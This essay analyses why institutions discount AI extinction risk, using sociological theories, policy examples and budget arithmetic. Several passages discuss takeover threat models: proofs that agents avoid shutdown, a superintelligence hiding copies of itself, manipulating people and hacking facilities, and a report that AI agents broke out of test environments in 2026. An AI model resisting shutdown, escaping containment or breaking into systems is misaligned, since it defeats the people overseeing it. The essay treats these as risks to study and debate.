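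Decoupling needn't be cynical. Meyer and Rowan thought the good faith that such ceremonies create is "in no way fraudulent", and they took no position on whether loosely run organisations serve society badly. George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006), in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*, argue that when decision makers can't interpret their situation clearly, they take substantive and symbolic actions that are decoupled from each other. This fairly describes OpenAI in the second half of 2026, when it moved engineers from products to security and also proposed limits on superintelligence without giving a number.

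*Speaking for Human Being* (2024) lists tautology and the neglect of power among the main criticisms of this family of theories. The charge of tautology has some force here, because if keeping a policy is ceremony and dropping it proves that it was ceremony all along, nothing a company does could count against the theory.

### Copying under uncertainty

DiMaggio and Powell (1983) gave three reasons why organisations in the same field become alike. Governments and other powerful bodies force organisations to conform, organisations that are unsure what to do copy others, and professionals carry the same standards from one employer to the next. DiMaggio and Powell linked this process to ambiguous goals and uncertain technology, both of which are common in AI safety. One would therefore expect similar AI safety rules in places whose circumstances differ, and expect organisations to adopt them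 before anyone knows whether they work.

Organisations have largely copied one another. Other developers wrote safety policies soon after Anthropic did. New York's governor matched California's law, citing uniformity. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar used the European Union's computing threshold in their bill to ban superintelligence. Organisations can also copy a retreat. Within ten months of Britain dropping "safety" from its institute's name, the American institute and the international network had done the same.

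Institutions can copy words and clauses from each other without being concerned about the risk, but copying doesn't show that they are unconcerned. A legislator may copy a law because she is worried and has no time to write her own, and a copied clause can still impose a fine.

### Fitting the problem to the tools

In 1972 Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen described organisations as, among other things, collections of solutions looking for problems. An agency has staff, legal powers and a budget before a new problem arrives. Its officials notice the part they can deal with and describe the whole problem in those terms. They leave out the rest, although nobody decided to ignore it.

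If this is right, different agencies should give the same risk different names, each based on the work the agency already did. The American executive order of June 2026 fits this prediction closely, since it left the National Security Agency to identify dangerous models by their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The European Union, which draws much of its power from its single market, defines systemic risk partly by the effect on that market.

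Britain's AI Security Institute is harder to explain, because it tests whether models can copy themselves and funds alignment research, and no older department was equipped to do either. But the government had staffed it with machine-learning researchers, so it too may have taken up problems it already had the tools to study.

The American order could also have come from officials who took hackers seriously but dismissed the idea of AI escaping human control as fantasy. To tell which explanation is right, one would need to know whether anyone proposed a test for loss of control and what the others said about it.

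### Accepting a fact and avoiding what follows from it

The sociologist Stanley Cohen distinguished three kinds of denial in *States of Denial* (2001). Some people deny that something happened. Others admit that it happened but call it something milder. In the third kind, which he called implicatory denial, people accept the fact and its meaning but avoid the implications for their own conduct.

In *Living in Denial* (2011), Kari Norgaard described something similar in a Norwegian town during an unusually warm winter. The snow came late, and the ski slopes had to rely on artificial snow. Residents knew about climate change and mostly believed in it, but they rarely discussed it. She attributes their silence to guilt, helplessness and local manners that kept the subject out of ordinary conversation, rather than to a lack of information.

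If the theory is right, people in this position will be uncomfortable with the subject and will act much the same after learning more. A few cases fit this pattern. One British parliamentarian accepted the warning during a briefing and then asked what anyone could do about it. The surveyed AI researchers who gave extinction a sizeable chance did not prefer slower progress to faster. But the briefings in Parliament are evidence against the theory, because the information changed what many legislators did, if only slightly.

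"Denial" also implies that the danger is real. Stanley Cohen wrote about atrocities that had taken place, and Norgaard could rely on established climate science. An official who puts the chance of extinction near zero isn't in denial in either writer's sense. The term applies only to someone who has accepted that the risk is real and could help reduce it.

### Silence and bad conversations

People may also stay silent because they don't know what others think. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple model of this in 1978. Suppose each of 100 legislators will speak out about AI once enough colleagues have. One will speak without waiting for anyone, another needs one colleague to speak first, another needs two, and so on up to 99. All 100 will end up speaking. Now suppose the legislator who needed one colleague to speak first needs two instead. The first legislator speaks and the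 other 99 stay silent, although opinion in the chamber has hardly changed.

Campaigns should therefore start slowly and speed up once supporters can see one another. ControlAI's campaign in Parliament did start slowly, but its published totals show no acceleration after about the hundredth signature. Members of Congress did speak up in quick succession after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, but they had also just seen AI agents break into other people's computers over the summer, so each had a reason to speak up that didn't depend on the others.

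Sceptics can also keep their views out of public debate. The senior House Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong would say so only anonymously. If most legislators privately agreed with that member, making their views common knowledge would end the alarm rather than spread it.

Critch and Krueger foresaw several ways discussion of the danger could break down. Too many false alarms could make people stop listening, political parties could adopt the subject, and researchers could withhold findings that were too dangerous to share. The danger's association with science fiction could also stop people from taking it as seriously as it deserves.

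Six years later, these fears have come true to different degrees. People in policy circles still associate loss of control with science fiction. There is now secrecy, at least in America, where the government has classified its test for dangerous models. The issue has been less politicised than climate change was. In Britain, party made little difference to who signed, and several bills in Congress have sponsors from both parties, although most of the members who demanded urgent action in September were Democrats.

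Critch and Krueger wanted someone to check whether the public and the experts agree about the risk. The public is more worried than the experts, which is the opposite of what one would expect if Hollywood had taught people to laugh at the danger.

### Money and rivalry

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members can each contribute little. Preventing human extinction is an extreme case of this problem. Critch and Krueger quote a 2007 paper in which Jason Matheny calls extinction risks market failures, because a person who pays to reduce them enjoys "no perceptible benefit" from doing so. If Olson's argument applies, we would expect AI companies to lobby more effectively than the rest of humanity, and the duties a bill places on them to weaken between its first draft and the final law.

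Some evidence fits the view that industry lobbying leads governments to discount the risk. Amendments to New York's law removed its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and British ministers met the industry far more often than its critics. But the European Union enacted fines for the same companies, and the companies don't all want the same thing. Anthropic has asked for a law that could block its own models. The British meetings are also ambiguous evidence, because a minister who already considers extinction a fantasy has good reason to spend her time with investors. Lobbying may determine whether ministers' doubts about the risk affect policy without having caused those doubts.

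Rivalry can explain why people who believe advanced AI is dangerous keep building it. Critch and Krueger describe two teams that both know how hard alignment is. Each is still tempted to move resources from safety to capability to win, and haste makes it harder to protect the models from theft or accidental release. If this explanation is right, such people should be willing to hold back when they are well ahead, refuse to when the race is close, and welcome a binding agreement that applies to everyone.

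Anthropic comes close to saying this outright in its revised policy, which allows a pause only if the company has a significant lead. It later went a little further than rivalry would predict by delaying without any agreement. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, however, both dismissed the proposal for a joint slowdown. Rivalry can explain this only if they believe the danger is real but distrust each other's promises, and there is little sign that Trump believes it. Swoboda and colleagues point out that no leading laboratory joined the pause called for in the 2023 open letter. They conclude that companies that wouldn't stop when profits were small are unlikely to stop once profits are large.

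### Is the argument too weak to act on?

All the explanations so far treat inaction as a failure. If the argument for existential risk is bad, inaction may simply be good judgment. Thorstad makes the most careful case for this. He separates three claims that people tend to run together:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose its power permanently.

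The argument for existential risk depends on the claim Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but its defenders mostly argue for milder claims. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

A slightly misaligned AI system need not cause a catastrophe. One that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A catastrophe requires a system that gives very little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or gives far more weight to something else. Thorstad thinks the usual examples of misalignment fall far short of this and often come from very simple systems, such as a program that learned to open chests with keys and then hoarded keys. Modern language models understand instructions much better. He told GPT-4o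 to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

He also examines a mathematical version of the argument, by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model, an agent moves between states in search of the best rewards, and shutdown is a single state that it can never leave. They prove that, among the ways of shuffling the rewards between states, at least as many favour a region with more options as favour one with fewer, so most reward schemes give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

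Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can count sheep, for example, but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will want to go there. Either engineers can remove the danger by adding a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that counting sheep forever is much like being switched off, in which case we can infer little about what it will do from the number of options. He adds that shuffled values are a poor guide to real ones. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he didn't get his values at random from his upbringing, and AIs don't get theirs at random from training.

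These are good objections to the proofs, but they don't rule out substantial risk. GPT-4o's answer shows that it can explain why mass murder is wrong, but not whether an agent would act on that reason in the middle of a difficult task. The agents that broke out of test environments in 2026 were presumably built on models that could have explained why people shouldn't break into other companies' computers. Those break-ins were nowhere near an attempt to disempower humanity, but they weaken the inference from a model's answers to its behavior.

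Catastrophic Goal Pursuit may also be a stronger claim than the argument needs. It concerns a wide range of agents, whereas Carlsmith's premise is only that some deployed systems will seek power. If companies run millions of agents, a rare fault could be enough. Thorstad could answer that tests and other AI systems would catch rare faults, in which case the disagreement is about how good the tests are.

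He claims only that the leading arguments don't establish their conclusion. He infers that governments should have arguments strong enough to match their level of concern, which seems too demanding a standard for taking precautions. A regulator can think the case unproven and still see a 1 per cent chance that its conclusion is true, a risk that would be intolerable for an aircraft.

### Checkpoints, Pascal's wager and past panics

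Less technical objections have probably reached more officials. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues argue that people would have many chances to stop a rogue superintelligence. One of the four is a vice president at Google. They write that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting or by changing the environment, and that AI is in no position to do any of these. They argue that AI depends on people for chips, electricity and cables, so a superintelligence would presumably want to keep us alive. It could do without us only after people had automated everything from mining to chip-making, and each step towards that would give people a chance to stop it.

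Swoboda and colleagues reply that checkpoints after superintelligence arrives are unreliable. Such a system could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons facilities and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to shut it down. A checkpoint before it arrives is more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger and agree to stop. New abilities sometimes appear without warning, and the tools for looking inside models can give misleading results.

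The reply's argument about later checkpoints is partly true by definition, since a superintelligence is defined as better than people at nearly everything. But hacking a bank would not give a machine a chip factory, and if it still needed human workers, it would have to keep them working. The argument about the earlier checkpoint is stronger because it depends only on how people behave, and companies have already shown that they are reluctant to stop.

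Richards and colleagues also compare the extinction argument to Pascal's wager, in which hell is so terrible that even a tiny chance of it should govern your whole life. If an outcome is infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes it outweigh every other problem. The comparison is a fair objection to arguments that depend on enormous numbers of future people. It is weak against someone who counts only the eight billion people alive now and thinks the chance is several per cent, because neither number is extreme.

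Their comparison with asteroids has the same weakness. They say society spends relatively little on preventing asteroid impacts because they are so unlikely. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth perhaps once in 100 million years, or about a one-in-a-million chance per century. In 2023 the median AI researcher put the risk from AI at 5 per cent, which is 50,000 times higher. Yet NASA's yearly spending on planetary defence is more than Britain gives its AI Security Institute.

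The best point Richards and colleagues make is that attention is limited. Governments pass only so many laws each year, and people take cues from one another about what to worry about. Richards and colleagues don't want research on existential risk to stop. They object only to ranking the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An official who agreed with them would do roughly what many officials do now, so that behavior can be explained without sociology.

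Swoboda and colleagues also consider the view that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or short-sighted, so governments could work on those failings and ignore superintelligence. They answer that somebody has to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter. They add that the claim is true but useless if every accident with technology counts as human failure.

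Blunter dismissals are also common in Washington. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, writes that the warnings are wrong and that the only question is why people make them. He groups them with failed predictions such as a magazine's 1964 announcement of an age of famine. He attributes the warnings to the memory of nuclear war, a loss of faith in democratic government, and an internet that rewards scary stories.

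A record of false alarms is a legitimate reason to start sceptical, but Lewis's list is weaker than it looks. One of his examples is a commentator who warned in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions. Lewis puts the COVID-19 death toll at 7 million, which is the official count, but the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in the first two years alone. Other predicted disasters didn't happen partly because people worked to prevent them, as plant breeders did with famine. Lewis's psychological explanation could also be true of people who happened to be right, and he doesn't discuss any step of the argument about AI.

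### Have institutions judged the argument, and can anyone tell?

If institutions discount the risk because they have studied the argument, then those that studied it most should be doing the least about it, and some should have published their reasons. This fits the 2009 panel of AI researchers, which considered an intelligence explosion and was sceptical, and the House of Lords, which called apocalyptic fears exaggerated. But the British institute, which has more expertise than almost any other public body, has kept working on loss of control. It may attract staff who were already worried, so this is only modest evidence that study increases concern. Most governments have published no assessment of the argument.

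The table sets this explanation beside the others.

| Explanation | Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupling | Organisations keep policies on paper, ignore them in practice and avoid inspection | Plausible for joint promises; Anthropic's deleted pledge counts against it |
| Imitation | Similar rules appear in dissimilar places before anyone knows whether they work | Good account of how wording spreads; no guide to concern |
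| Fitting the problem to the tools | Each agency describes the risk in terms of its existing powers | Strong for the American order; doubtful for the British institute |
| Avoiding the implications | People who accept the risk avoid the subject, and information changes little | Fits some individuals; the briefings in Parliament count against it |
| Lack of common knowledge | Support grows slowly, then quickly once people can see it | Slow start confirmed, later acceleration unconfirmed |
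| Lobbying | Duties weaken between draft and law | Fits New York; European fines and a divided industry count against it |
| Rivalry | Believers hold back only when ahead and want a binding agreement | Best account of the companies; weak for governments |
| Considered disbelief | Those who study the argument most do least, and say why | Fits the 2009 panel and individual critics; rarely documented in governments |

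Several of these explanations can apply to one organisation at once. A ministry might copy another country's law, enforce only the part that suits its existing staff, and employ a director who thinks the subject is silly.

### What a 1 per cent risk would be worth to the Treasury

Budgets seem to avoid these difficulties, since they show what a government is willing to give up. When British officials appraise projects such as road schemes, they value each death prevented at about £2 million. Britain has about 69 million people. A 1 per cent chance that all of them die amounts to 690,000 expected deaths, so eliminating that risk would be worth about £1.4 trillion, roughly the British government's total annual spending.

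If the 1 per cent risk is spread evenly over 25 years, a cost-benefit rule would justify spending up to £55 billion a year, close to the British defence budget. The AI Security Institute has received about £66 million a year, less than one eight-hundredth of that, and much of its work is on other dangers, such as cyberattacks and fraud.

The rule is unreliable at this scale. Economists base the value of a life on what people will pay to avoid small risks, and nobody has £2 million to spend on every such danger. American regulators use more than $13 million per life. At that value, removing a 1 per cent risk to 340 million Americans would be worth about $44 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. The rule also leaves out foreigners and future generations, and counting them would raise the total. But the inputs don't need to be exact, because halving the value of a life, or the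 risk, would still leave an enormous gap.

The gap still doesn't show that the government is discounting a risk it believes in. No amount of money will remove the whole danger, so what matters is how much of it the next pound would remove:

*justified spending = yearly risk × share of the risk removed × population × value of a life*

With the British figures, a second £66 million a year would be worth spending if it cut the yearly chance of extinction by more than about one in two million. A government that follows the rule and doesn't spend the money must think the cut would be smaller than that. But the size of the cut depends on both the yearly risk and the share of it the money would remove, so the budget alone doesn't show whether the government thinks the risk is low or thinks the money would do little to reduce it.

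A minister who accepted the 1 per cent would be putting the risk at one in 2,500 a year. She could consistently refuse the money out of helplessness if she thought it would remove less than about one part in 840 of that risk, perhaps because the models that worry her are in California. Her colleague might sign the same budget out of disbelief, thinking the money would remove a tenth of whatever risk exists but putting that risk below one in 200,000 a year.

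A third minister might believe that the risk is real and that the remedy would work, while her department sets its budget by adding 2 per cent to last year's. That would be decoupling, and the equation wouldn't describe the decision. An outsider could tell these cases apart only by seeing the officials' own estimates or by watching how they respond when offered a cheap and effective measure.

### How far the comparison with climate change goes

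People who think institutions underrate AI often point to climate science, where experts were too cautious. Critch and Krueger cite a 2013 paper in which Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argue that climate scientists may systematically understate their estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. Brysse and her colleagues called this "erring on the side of least drama" and traced it to scientific norms such as restraint and scepticism. For example, the United Nations climate panel's 2007 projections of sea-level rise left out faster ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because scientists didn't understand it well enough to quantify it.

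Krueger's account of scientists who hesitated to speak up about AI suggests that official assessments of its risks may be too mild for the same reason. But while tide gauges show whether climate scientists understated sea level rise, nothing comparable measures the risk of extinction from AI. Experts' estimates range from almost zero to more than 50 percent, and no one can say that they are too low on average without already knowing the correct figure.

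AI researchers also face pressure in both directions. Bruce Schneier, by signing the extinction statement, took a more dramatic position in public than he held in private. Oil companies spent years casting doubt on climate science, whereas some of the loudest warnings about AI come from companies that sell it. A legislator therefore knows which way to correct for commercial bias in the climate debate, but not in the AI debate, where companies have interests on both sides.

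Governments can also measure their progress on climate change. A country can promise to emit fewer tonnes of carbon dioxide, others can roughly check whether it did, and each tonne avoided helps a little. Legislators who write rules for AI mostly count the computing power used to train a model, which is a measure of the model's size and, at best, a rough guide to what it might do.
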